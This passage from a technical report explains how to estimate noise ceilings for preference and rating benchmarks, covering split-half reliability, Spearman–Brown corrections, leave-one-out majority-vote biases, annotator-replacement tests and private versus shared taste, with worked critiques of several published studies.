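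They then ranked the new questions by average answer, by how much answers varied, and by the difference between groups, such as city and county residents. They compared the model's rankings with those from 1,161 real respondents. To find out how high the rank correlations could go, they randomly split the respondents in half 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' rankings. They call this correlation the ceiling in their main results and give the Spearman–Brown and square-root corrections in an appendix. The table applies both corrections to the published figures.

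| Ranking of questions by | Correlation between two halves | Corrected ceiling | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Black–White difference | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Difference between full-time employed and unemployed | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

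GPT-4.1 had reached the ceiling on the city–county and employment differences according to the uncorrected figures. With the corrections, it was 0.09 below the ceiling on the first and 0.27 below on the second. These gaps are imprecise because each correlation is based on only 21 or 22 questions and the formulas are approximate for rank correlations.

A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the 2024 survey produced a ranking of the conservative–liberal differences that correlated with a random half of the respondents at 0.47, although the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.35. Bafna and colleagues explain that this is possible because a prediction has no sampling noise of its own. A noise-free prediction could correlate with either half at up to √0.35, or 0.59, which is well above the model's 0.47.

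### How reliability grows with the number of raters

The formula 2r/(1 + r) gives the effect of doubling a panel. In general, if a single rating has reliability ρ₁, the average of k ratings has reliability

R = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

The single-rating reliability is a form of the intraclass correlation, which *Assessing reliability in neuroimaging research through intra-class effect decomposition (ICED)* describes as the variance between the units of measurement divided by the total variance. For ratings, the units are items, so

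ρ₁ = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

Averaging k ratings divides the within-item variance by k, and rearranging the result gives the general formula. Some papers report the intraclass correlation for one rating and others for the average of all k, so readers need to check which one a paper reports before calculating a ceiling.

The same method works for votes on pairs if researchers code the votes as 0 or 1 and put the items in random order. The reliability of one vote is then 2A − 1, where A is pairwise agreement. In the toy benchmark from the previous section, A is 0.70, so one vote has a reliability of 0.40. The share of five raters who choose the first item has a reliability of 0.77, so a perfect model's correlation with that share would be 0.88. This correlation ceiling is not interchangeable with the accuracy ceiling of 0.82 on five-rater majorities.

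In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied these formulas to a much noisier judgement, how safe a place feels. They built a pedestrian route planner that prioritises streets that look safe. A vision-language model captions each street-level photograph, and a classifier uses the caption to label the place as low, neutral or high risk. To test the labels, they collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs of Huddersfield, England, over 70 participant sessions. Participants imagined standing in each place and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5.

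Two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. Over 2,000 random splits, the halves correlated at 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, or 0.725, but Parkinson and colleagues report 0.737. Their figure matches the ceiling implied by the single-rating reliability they report, 0.138, and the average of 7.4 ratings per photograph. The classifier's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, which is about 36% of either ceiling (the paper gives 35%) and accounts for about 13% of the explainable variance.

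A single-rating reliability of 0.138 means that differences between photographs account for only about 14% of the variance in individual ratings. Ratings of the same photograph had a standard deviation of about 1 point, which implies that the expected ratings of different photographs had a standard deviation of only about 0.4. More raters would raise the ceiling, from about 0.37 with one rating per photograph to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

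These projections assume that every photograph has the same number of ratings, but 16 photographs shown to every participant had about 64 ratings each, while most of the others had about five. If five is the better figure for a typical photograph, a reliability of 0.525 implies a single-rating reliability of 0.18, and the ceiling with twenty ratings would be 0.90. Parkinson and colleagues call their estimate an approximation because the number of ratings varied between photographs.

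Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether a better classifier would agree more closely with residents. They chose a second system that scored 44% higher on their development benchmark (0.840 against 0.584 on macro-F1, a classification score averaged over the classes). Its correlation with the Huddersfield ratings was 0.250, no better than the original system's 0.262. They suggest that two such different systems would score alike if an external constraint limited both.

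Both systems are far below the ceiling, so disagreement among raters is not that constraint. Their predictions also correlated with each other at only 0.155, so they were picking up largely different information. Simple algebra shows that putting the two sets of predictions on the same scale and averaging them would give a correlation of about 0.34 with the ratings, so there was more to predict than either system had learned. Parkinson and colleagues also offer a more plausible explanation, that the benchmark used for training had only 49 images, taken in a different country with a different camera setup.

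### Five estimators and their assumptions

Maier and colleagues compared five methods of estimating a noise ceiling for brain recordings. They derived formulas for how four of the methods behave, analysed the fifth geometrically, and checked the results on simulated recordings with a known ceiling and on three real datasets.

Two of the estimators, the split-half method and the across-trial variance method, apply when a model predicts the average of several recordings, or trials. The across-trial variance method needs no splitting. It measures how much the trials vary for each stimulus and divides that variance by the number of trials to find how much noise remains in the averages. It then subtracts this noise variance from the total variance of the averages. The ceiling is the square root of the fraction of the total variance that remains.

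The other three apply when a model predicts individual trials. One correlates a trial with the average of the others (the next section covers the equivalent for raters). Another correlates a trial with the average of all trials, including itself. The third trains a linear model to predict a trial from the others, then extrapolates to an unlimited number of trials.

| Estimator | If every trial contains the same signal | If the signal differs between people |
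|---|---|---|
| Split halves with Spearman–Brown | Correct for an even number of equally noisy trials | Too low, but less so with more trials |
| Across-trial variance | Correct | Too low, but less so with more trials |
| One trial against the average of the others | Too low, but approaches the ceiling | Stays too low |
| One trial against the average of all | Usually too high, but approaches the ceiling | Ends up too low |
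| Linear prediction from the other trials | Too low when trials are few or short | Can approach the ceiling, but needs very long recordings |

The split-half and variance methods assume that each recording consists of a signal common to all trials plus independent noise. If the noise is not independent, every estimator is too high, because noise that recurs across trials looks like signal. In a study of training runs, for example, Duan measured each run's gain by subtracting an estimate of the base model's success rate on each problem. Every run used the same estimate, so any error in it appeared in all the gains and made the runs seem to agree. With separate estimates for the two sides of each comparison, the ceiling fell from 0.89 to 0.80 for one base model and from 0.90 to 0.84 for the other.

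The assumption of a common signal often fails when the trials come from different people. One of Maier and colleagues' datasets contains brain scans of 16 people watching an episode of the television series *Sherlock*. Their brains respond differently, and a model fitted to each person separately can learn those differences. Estimators that compare people with one another count the differences as noise and put the ceiling too low. Researchers cannot tell from the recordings how much too low, because simulations with different true ceilings can produce the same estimates. For averaged recordings, the true ceiling could lie anywhere between the variance estimate and 1.

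For averages, Maier and colleagues recommend the across-trial variance method, but only as a lower bound if the signal differs between trials. For individual trials with a common signal, the correlation with the other trials usually gives a lower bound, and the correlation with all trials usually gives an upper bound. If the signal differs, they recommend using the highest lower bound, chosen on separate validation data. Researchers who have only a lower bound should report a range, from the model's raw score to that score divided by the bound and capped at 1. With a bound of 0.725, the street-safety classifier's range would be 0.26 to 0.36.

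The same algebra applies to ratings, with raters in place of trials and items in place of stimuli. The variance method is convenient for preference data because it works with an odd number of raters, and panels of three or five are common. The variances have to be calculated with n − 1 in the denominator, since dividing by n makes the ceiling too high.

Differences in taste between raters are analogous to differences between brains, but whether they make the estimate too low depends on the model's data. A reward model that is given only the items cannot predict a particular panel's tastes, so the split-half estimate is the correct ceiling for it. A model trained on the same panel's ratings of other items could learn, for example, that these raters like long answers more than most people do. It could then score above the split-half estimate, which would be only a lower bound on its ceiling.

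Raters' errors may also be correlated. If raters tend to favour the answer on the left, and every rater sees the two answers in the same order, both halves of the panel will share the bias. The estimated ceiling will then be too high for a model that does not know the answers' positions.

### Majority votes, kappa and alpha

The Spearman–Brown formula works because averaging k ratings divides their noise variance by k. Taking a majority vote doesn't have this effect, so the formula gives the wrong answer when applied to the agreement between the majority votes of two halves of a panel.

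In the toy benchmark, with the items in random order, the majorities of two three-person panels correlate at 0.53. The general formula predicts that the majorities of two nine-person panels would correlate at 0.77, but the true figure is 0.64. The error grows with panel size because the formula's prediction rises towards 1, while the evenly split 30% of pairs keep the true correlation from exceeding 0.70. For vote shares, the formula is exact, and it predicts the rise in reliability from 0.67 with three raters to 0.86 with nine. To find a majority-label ceiling, researchers have to estimate how p varies between pairs and apply the binomial formula for M(m) to each pair.

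Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are not ceilings either. Both measure how much more often raters agree than they would by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement, and alpha also allows for missing ratings and any number of raters. Chance agreement in the toy benchmark is 50%, so the raters' agreement of 70% corresponds to a kappa of 0.40, and the single-label ceiling of 75.5% corresponds to a kappa of 0.51. A model can therefore exceed the raters' kappa, just as it can exceed A.

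Expected kappa and alpha don't depend on the number of raters per item, even though averaging fifty raters instead of five gives much more reliable labels and therefore a higher ceiling. When the two options appear in random order, both statistics are close to the single-vote reliability, 2A − 1, so researchers can use either one as ρ₁ in the Spearman–Brown formula if the labels are vote shares.

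### Models with random outputs

The ceilings so far assume that a model gives the same prediction every time, but many models do not. A chatbot acting as a judge may change its verdict when asked again, and a reward model may rank items differently if retrained from a different random starting point. This randomness lowers the average score and is unrelated to disagreement among raters.

Re Depaolini and Hasson measured it by training each of six image models ten times with different random seeds. The predictions of two runs of the same model correlated at between 0.81 and 0.91 on average. Treating this as the model's reliability, they estimated the highest correlation that a single run could be expected to reach:

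ceiling for one run = √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the model)

With a rating reliability of 0.67, this gives between 0.74 and 0.78, compared with 0.82 for a model without random variation. The lower figures help interpret one run of a particular model, but they are not noise ceilings for the benchmark, because developers can remove much of the randomness by averaging several runs.

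The average of all 60 runs correlated with the ratings at 0.73, while single runs of the best model averaged 0.64. Removing that model's random variation would have raised its correlation only to about 0.67 (0.64/√0.91). The rest of the gain must have come from combining models that learned different things.

A similar loss affects accuracy on pairs. Suppose 75% of people prefer one answer, and a chatbot judge picks that answer on 90% of its attempts. It will match a random rater's vote 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), five percentage points below the ceiling for that pair. Taking the judge's most common verdict over several attempts would recover most of the loss.

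## Ceilings from holding out one rater

When a benchmark's labels are majority votes, researchers often estimate its limit by asking how well one person predicts what the others chose. The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove one rater's vote on a pair.
2. Take the majority of the remaining votes as the label.
3. Record whether the removed vote matches that label.
4. Put the vote back, repeat for every other rater, and average over raters and pairs.

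With five raters, holding one out leaves four, who can split two to two. A fair calculation counts this tie as half a match, which is what a coin toss would give on average. Dropping ties removes many of the contested pairs and makes the raters look more consistent.

When ties count as half, the majority of four votes is no better a label than the majority of three. If one of the four votes is dropped at random, a three–one majority is still a majority, and a two–two tie goes either way with equal probability, which on average is the same as counting it as half. Holding out one of five raters therefore compares that person with the equivalent of a three-person panel.

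The result is the typical-rater score. In the toy benchmark it is 0.73 with five raters, between the pairwise agreement of 0.70 and the single-label ceiling of 0.755. If raters vote independently, this score cannot exceed the single-label ceiling, which limits any prediction of a single vote, including one made from the other raters' majority. But a model scored against five-vote majorities has a ceiling of 0.82 on the same pairs. If it scores 0.75, it has outperformed a typical rater and can still gain seven points.

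### Two bounds from brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers pair this calculation with a second one. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* represents each participant's data as a table of how differently the brain responded to each pair of stimuli. Correlating each participant's table with the average of the other participants' tables gives a lower bound on the noise ceiling, because an average of a few people is a noisy estimate of the true model. Correlating each table with the average of all the tables, including that participant's own, gives an upper bound. With suitable rescaling, this average has the highest possible mean correlation with the participants' tables, so no model can exceed the upper bound on this sample.

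*Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that researchers cannot reject a model whose score is not significantly below the ceiling. They would need more data to find its remaining flaws.

*Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* describes this upper bound as slightly too high, but the error depends on the number of people. If the data were pure noise, each of n people would still correlate at 1/√n with an average that included them, which is 0.29 for twelve people and 0.45 for five.

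The upper bound can fail when people's brains respond differently. Maier and colleagues trace this failure to models that make a separate prediction for each person, and say it doesn't affect methods that make one prediction for everyone. A typical reward model makes the same prediction whoever is rating, so the upper bound holds for it.

The same two bounds exist for votes. With five raters, the upper bound is the average of max(votes)/5, where max(votes) is the number of votes for the more popular item. This is the vote-share estimate described earlier, which is too high when there are few raters. If raters flip coins, the true ceiling is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.75 with three raters, 0.69 with five, 0.60 with fifteen and 0.56 with fifty.

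### Five designers and five coin-flippers

*TASTE*, the paper on the designer dataset, reports a "leave-one-out" ceiling of 0.741, which it describes as the accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four. But its formula, max(votes)/5, takes the majority over all five designers, so each designer's own vote helps decide the label they are scored against.

The difference matters most on pairs with a three–two vote. Three of the five designers match the five-vote majority, so the formula gives 0.6. In a true hold-out, removing one of those three leaves a two–two tie, which counts as half a match. Removing one of the other two leaves a three–one majority against that designer, which counts as no match. The correct value is therefore 3/5 × 1/2 = 0.3.

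The paper publishes how often each vote split occurred. The table combines those shares with the score for each split. The hold-out and agreement columns, and all estimates derived from them below, are this report's own calculations.

| Vote | Designers' pairs | Coin-flippers' pairs | Rater kept in the majority | Rater held out | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
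| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.25% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Five raters voting at random would score 0.6875 by the published formula and 0.50 when one rater is held out. The designers score 0.741 and 0.60 respectively, so their published figure is only about five percentage points above the random score. The paper makes this gap look larger by listing 0.625 as the value for random raters. That number is the share of random votes that split three to two, while the paper's own probabilities give a score of 0.6875.

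Pairwise agreement is 0.576, and a separate statistic in the paper, Kendall's τ, gives the same value. Each designer ranked four images per prompt, and τ is the share of image pairs that two designers order the same way minus the share they order differently. Agreement is therefore (1 + τ)/2. The average τ over the nine design criteria is 0.152, which gives 0.576.

The designers agree least on colour harmony, where true hold-out gives about 0.56 instead of the published 0.723. They agree most on whether the requested text appears correctly, where true hold-out gives 0.65 instead of 0.767.

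Given the agreement of 0.576, the bounds derived earlier put the single-label ceiling between 0.58 and 0.695. The vote shares also show that four designers are unanimous 24.5% of the time, which narrows the range to between 0.63 and 0.685. The same method puts the ceiling for predicting a five-vote majority between 0.70 and 0.81.

### Fitting a distribution to the votes

A single estimate requires an assumption about how vote probabilities vary from pair to pair. One convenient choice is a symmetric beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with one parameter, a. A large a puts most pairs near an even split, and a small a puts most of them near unanimity. The number of votes for the first item then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and pairwise agreement is

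A = (a + 1)/(2a + 1)

For the designers, A = 0.576 gives a = 2.8. The fitted curve predicts that 17.4% of votes will be unanimous, 35.8% four to one and 46.9% three to two, all within half a percentage point of the published shares. It also predicts something nobody measured, that a sixth designer would agree with the majority of the first five about 61% of the time.

| | Five coin-flippers | Designers |
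|---|---|---|
| Published formula, max(votes)/5 | 0.6875 | 0.741 |
| One rater against the other four | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Two raters agree | 0.50 | 0.576 |
| Single-label ceiling | 0.50 | 0.63–0.685 (fitted: 0.66) |
| Ceiling for five-vote majorities | 0.50 | 0.70–0.81 (fitted: 0.76) |

The fitted values are less trustworthy than the ranges because a curve can fit three vote shares well and still have the wrong shape. The same five designers judged every prompt in their half of the study, but both the fitted values and the ranges treat designers as independent draws from a larger population. A model trained on these designers' votes could therefore exceed the ceilings by learning their particular tastes.

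### Which label the model was predicting

The paper compares its trained model's accuracy of 0.611 with the 0.741 and concludes that substantial headroom remains. Whether that comparison is valid depends on which label the model was predicting. It must have been the majority vote, even though the training examples were the designers' individual votes. The model scored 0.602 on pairs where the vote split three to two, and a prediction tested against the individual votes on such a pair can match at most three of the five, or 0.600.

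The single-label ceiling of 0.66 therefore does not apply to this model. Its limit is the majority-label ceiling of about 0.76, and the comparable human score is the sixth designer's 0.61. The model is about as accurate as a typical designer and well below the ceiling. The published 0.741 greatly overstates human performance and is close to the majority-label ceiling only by coincidence. If the raters flipped coins, the same formula would overstate their accuracy by almost 19 points.

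The paper offers a second cap, 0.767, which assumes that a perfect model would get every five–nil and four–one pair right and do no better than chance on three–two pairs. The first assumption is too generous, because raters flipping coins would still produce a five–nil or four–one vote on 37.5% of pairs, and nobody can predict which item will win those. The second is too strict, because three–two majorities are partly predictable. If 75% of designers prefer an item, it will win 75% of the three–two votes on that pair.

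Under the fitted curve, a perfect model would be right on about 87% of the lopsided pairs and 63% of the three–two pairs. The two errors nearly cancel, so 0.767 is a reasonable estimate of the ceiling. But the vote shares are compatible with a ceiling as high as 0.81, so 0.767 isn't a strict bound. The paper advises treating any accuracy above 0.78 as a sign of leaked labels or a wrong answer key, but a model might reach that level without either problem.

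### Speech that listeners can barely tell apart

Larger panels reduce this bias, but selecting the clearest pairs can bring it back. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez et al., 2026) tests whether automatic quality scores predict which of two synthetic voice clips people prefer. One of its six datasets, TTS-HP, contains clips from four commercial systems, with 15 votes per pair. On pairs with a clear majority, 76.4% of listeners agreed with the majority, which the paper calls the human ceiling.

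When Asonitis and colleagues split each pair's listeners into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time. On BVCC, a dataset of older systems with audible defects, the corresponding figures were 88.7% and 81%.

The 76.4% is biased upward for two reasons. Each listener's own vote counts toward the majority they are supposed to match, and the calculation leaves out pairs without a clear majority. The paper does not report how large a majority had to be. Fifteen listeners choosing between the two options at random, with equal probability, would match their own majority 60% of the time over all pairs. They would match it 70% of the time on pairs where at least ten of them agreed, and 76% where at least eleven agreed. Depending on the threshold, listeners with no shared preference could have produced almost the published figure.

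The half-panels give a better estimate. If we treat each half's majority as one vote, the bounds from pairwise agreement put the ceiling for predicting a half-panel between 0.53 and 0.62. The majority of all fifteen raters is somewhat easier to predict, with a ceiling of at most about 0.67. The best single metric scored 0.528, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Asonitis and colleagues place it almost 24 points below the human ceiling, but the true gap is at most about 14 points and could be close to zero.

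Other evidence in the paper suggests that people have little shared preference among these clips. Each of the four systems won between 49% and 51% of its votes, and listeners took about as long to decide on pairs where they agreed as on pairs where they disagreed. The metrics did work in a separate test with altered copies of clean clips, where they ranked the original above a version with added background noise at least 98% of the time.

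The supposed ceiling on BVCC is too low. Three metrics exceeded the listeners' 88.7%, with SCOREQ the highest at 90.9%. The metrics were predicting which clip had the higher average rating, which varies less than one listener's opinion.

### An audit of HelpSteer3 that leaves out ties

A study can hold raters out correctly and still overstate their consistency. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) examined HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators say which of two chatbot answers is better and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 3. To test whether strong preferences from some annotators predict that another will take the same side, the study held out each annotator in turn, but counted the held-out vote only if all the remaining annotators agreed with one another.

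Held-out annotators chose the same side as the others 96.35% of the time when the others' preferences were weak, and 100% of the time when they were moderate or strong. The difference between weak and strong was 3.65 percentage points (95% CI 2.98 to 4.32). Strength ratings therefore help predict whether another annotator will make the same choice.

The percentages include a vote only when the other raters agree, as Khorasani and colleagues stress. The published counts fit exactly if every pair had three votes, with 2,349 pairs unanimous and 118 split two to one. On a two-to-one pair, the audit counts only the dissenter's vote, because removing either of the other two leaves a tie. Over all strengths, this rule gives 98.4% agreement. Counting each tie as half a match lowers that to 96.8%, which doubles disagreement from 1.6% to 3.2%.

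This error differs from the one caused by counting the rater's own vote in the majority. Raters who flipped coins would still score 50% under the audit's rule, because the held-out vote isn't used to compute the label. The rule overstates agreement only because it gives more weight to clear pairs.

Even 96.8% is very high for comparisons of chatbot answers. Filtering out contested pairs, as was done for the original release of HelpSteer2, would help explain it. If so, the figure would not show how much people agree on chatbot answers in general.

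Khorasani and colleagues also compared the annotations with the combined label produced from those same annotations. Agreement was 100% at every strength. They did not use this result because it was not an independent check.

### Making the comparison fair

People and models should predict labels from panels of the same size. In the designer dataset, the held-out designer is scored against a label from the other four votes, while the model is scored against a label from all five. One remedy is to score the model against each of the four-vote labels as well. Its published accuracy on each kind of vote split implies a score of about 0.58 on those labels, compared with the designers' 0.60. Researchers could also recruit extra raters and score them against the full panel's majority. The typical-rater score would then be directly comparable with the model's accuracy, although neither would be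 the ceiling.

Confidence intervals should reflect the choice of raters as well as the choice of pairs. The usual method is the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate many times on random resamples of the data. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* supports resampling the participants, the stimuli or both, and describes its basic version as slightly optimistic.

Pairs that share a prompt should stay together in each resample. The designer dataset has 720 prompts, each with four images that form six pairs, so its 4,320 pairs contain less information than 4,320 independent pairs would. The choice of prompts gives the 0.60 a margin of error of at most about two percentage points.

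The choice of designers could matter more, since each half of the study had only five. In each half, one designer agreed with the others noticeably less than the rest did. A different five might have produced a different score, and the vote shares alone do not show how different.

A bootstrap over raters can draw the same person twice. If one copy is held out while the other helps to form the label, the person is partly predicting their own vote, and the score is too high again. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all copies of a rater on the same side of the comparison, or by leaving out one rater at a time to see how much the estimate changes.

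### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Some researchers need to know only whether a model can do an annotator's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test for this. It needs at least three human annotators and, in most of their experiments, between 50 and 150 items:

1. Hold out one annotator.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining annotators the model matches, and how many the held-out annotator matches.
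3. Give a win to whichever matches more. If they match equally many, both get a win.
4. Test whether the model's share of wins is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The model and the person are scored against the same labels, so neither has the advantage of a larger panel. The margin allows for the lower cost of using a model, so a model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

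They tested six language models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with at least one prompting method. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority there 68% of the time, slightly more than the 66% agreement between two experts, but it beat none of the three annotators. The dataset had only about two judgments per conversation pair, so holding out one expert usually left only one vote for comparison.

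The test also produces a score for comparing models, the average share of items on which the model does at least as well as a held-out annotator. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model reaches the maximum of 1 if it always predicts the majority vote of the whole panel, including the held-out annotator. No model that sees only the items can reliably do this, so 1 is not a noise ceiling. If three annotators chose between two options by coin flip, any such model would average 0.875, because a tie counts as a win for both the model and the annotator.

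In that situation, a model that guessed at random would usually pass the test with 100 items and a margin of 0.2. It would be as good as the humans it replaced, since their votes were unpredictable. Calderon and colleagues expect models to pass less often when annotators disagree, but a wide margin can outweigh this effect when there are only two options.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same authors, recommends running a replacement test only if the annotators' agreement has a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.2. The designers' agreement of 0.576 corresponds to an alpha of about 0.15, so their votes would not qualify.

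Their version also works when different people label different items, as in most preference datasets. It draws a panel of human votes for each item, replaces one vote with the model's, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees nearly as much as the all-human panel. The test resamples items and votes many times, drawing the votes for each panel without replacement. By default, it allows the model to increase disagreement by up to 10%.

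Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 with the best prompting method for each. In many of these cases, the mixed panel agreed more than the all-human one, which can happen if a model follows the shared preference more consistently than a typical person. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest separately testing each group whose views matter to the researchers.

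## How much of the disagreement is really irreducible

The ceilings in the previous sections take the raters' votes as given, but those votes depend on what researchers ask and how they ask it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar pairs of chatbot answers were. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61 when they judged similarity in form and 0.33 when they judged similarity in meaning.

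The format of the question matters too, though it barely changed overall agreement in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). In that study, 33 graduate students labelled 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students on each pair. Each student labelled the same pairs twice, once by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 and once by saying which answer was better and by how much. The two students reached the same verdict (first answer, second answer or neither) on 54% of pairs with separate scores and 59% with direct comparisons.

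However, the students mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets of strongly contested pairs was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Students gave the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time, hardly more often than they agreed with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the pairs themselves. That may be right, but with only two students per pair, many disagreements are accidental, and a second round in the same format might also have produced disagreements about different pairs. Testing this would have required the students to repeat a format.

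### Four parts of a rating

Statisticians divide the variance of ratings into parts. The simplest useful model of a rating is

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item effect + residual

The item effect is how much people in general like an item compared with the average item. The rater effect is how generous or strict a person is across all items. The rater-by-item effect is a person's lasting opinion of a particular item, beyond what their strictness and the item's general appeal would predict. The residual is whatever would change if the same person rated the same item again. When a rater chooses between two items, their strictness applies to both and cancels out.

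If each person rates each item only once, nobody can separate the last two parts. Suppose Ana scores a poster two points higher than its general appeal and her usual strictness would predict. She may love it, or she may have clicked carelessly. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because each new rating also combines a lasting opinion with a momentary error. *Modeling unit non-response and validity of online teaching evaluation in higher education*, an analysis of students' ratings of lecturers, leaves 71% of the variance in a residual that mixes the two.

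A second rating from the same person solves the problem. The item, the rater and the rater's lasting opinion are the same both times, so any difference between the two ratings comes from the two residuals. Half the average squared difference is therefore the residual variance. Suppose ratings have a total variance of 4, of which items account for 1 and raters for 0.5. The remaining 2.5 could be taste, error or a mixture, and the repeats show which:

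| | Raters mostly repeat themselves | Raters have no lasting opinions of particular items |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared difference between repeats | 2 | 5 |
| Residual variance | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rater-by-item variance | 1.5 | 0 |
| Highest correlation with one rating, seeing only the item | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Highest correlation with one rating, also knowing the rater | 0.87 | 0.61 |

The first round of ratings could look the same in both columns. The ceiling for an ordinary reward model is also the same, since it cannot use one person's taste even when that taste is stable. Repeat ratings change the estimated ceiling only for a model that receives the rater's identity as input.

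The same reasoning works for votes. A personal ceiling is the best score a model could get if it knew each rater perfectly. We can estimate its range from how often people agree with themselves, using the same bounds that give the range of the single-label ceiling from how often people agree with each other. In the memory study described at the start, participants repeated 73.9% of their choices on the pairs where they had called one answer "much better". That puts the personal ceiling on such pairs between 0.74 and 0.85, before accounting for the uncertainty from the small number of repeats.

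### Faces and abstract paintings

In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used repeated ratings to measure how much judgments of beauty depend on the individual rater. He treated rater-by-item variance as private taste and item variance as shared taste, and found that the two contributed about equally for faces.

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied his method to 100 male faces and 100 abstract paintings. Ninety-five women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rated every image on a seven-point scale and rated them all again a week later. The table gives the results for the half of the group who rated according to their own taste, along with the ceilings that the variances imply.

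| | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Rater by item | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Residual | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Highest correlation with one rating, seeing only the image | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Highest correlation with one rating, also knowing the rater | 0.87 | 0.90 |

With only the first session, 69% of the variance in the ratings of paintings would have looked like unexplained disagreement. The second session shows that two-thirds of that disagreement was stable. Ratings of paintings are much harder to predict than ratings of faces for a model given only the image, but they would be almost equally predictable for a model that also had perfect information about each woman's taste.

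Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the group to rate the images as other people would. The item's share of the variance rose from 44.7% to 50.7% for faces and from 15.9% to 17.9% for paintings. Changing the instructions therefore raised the ceiling for a general model slightly.

The shares also depend on which images the researchers choose. Hönekopp warned that a set of similar items makes private taste look more important, because there is less for people to agree about. Leder and colleagues therefore picked images that varied widely in appeal. Many preference benchmarks compare answers from chatbots of similar quality, which makes private taste look more important.

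Repeated ratings can make the residual look too small, because people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, tested this by giving each image a name, such as Liv or Fred, and later asking people to rate the images from the names alone. When people rated a single image repeatedly, memory accounted for half of the measured variance. With nine or more images, it changed the variance by only about 10%. A long gap between ratings makes remembering less likely but gives people time to change their minds, and the calculation then counts a real change of taste as error. In the study of similarity between chatbot answers, raters saw repeated pairs after a substantial gap, with the order of the answers reversed. Without the reversal, a rater who always favours the answer on the left would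 look perfectly consistent.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* describes people's agreement with themselves as an upper bound on their expected agreement with each other. A model can exceed this bound because its predictions need not contain the momentary errors in people's ratings. In the study by Leder and colleagues, women's two sets of ratings of the paintings correlated at 0.71 on average, so a model that perfectly predicted a woman's taste could correlate with either set of her ratings at about √0.71, or 0.84.

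### The magic barrier

Developers of recommender systems faced the same limit when they tried to predict how many stars a user would give a film. They called it the magic barrier, a term from a 2004 paper by Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it by treating each rating as the user's expected rating of that film plus random noise. The best possible recommender predicts the expected rating exactly, so its errors consist only of the noise. Its root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, is

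magic barrier = √(average noise variance over users and films)

Recommenders make predictions for a known user, so this barrier limits personalised prediction. A user's inconsistency raises it, but unusual taste in films does not.

To measure how much a user's ratings of the same film vary, researchers asked users of Moviepilot, a commercial film website, to re-rate films. In April and May 2011, 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The published procedure takes the mean of a user's two ratings of a film, squares each rating's distance from it, and averages the squares.

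This procedure divides by the number of ratings, n, instead of n − 1, so with two ratings per film it underestimates the noise variance by half. If someone rates a film 7 and later 8, it gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The true barrier is therefore about 41% higher than the estimate.

The mistake matters because Said and Bellogín propose that any recommender with an error below the estimated barrier is probably fitting noise. If the barrier is set too low, a recommender that has reached the true limit will still appear to have plenty of room to improve. Some of the measured noise could also be changes in taste, since the original ratings predate the survey.

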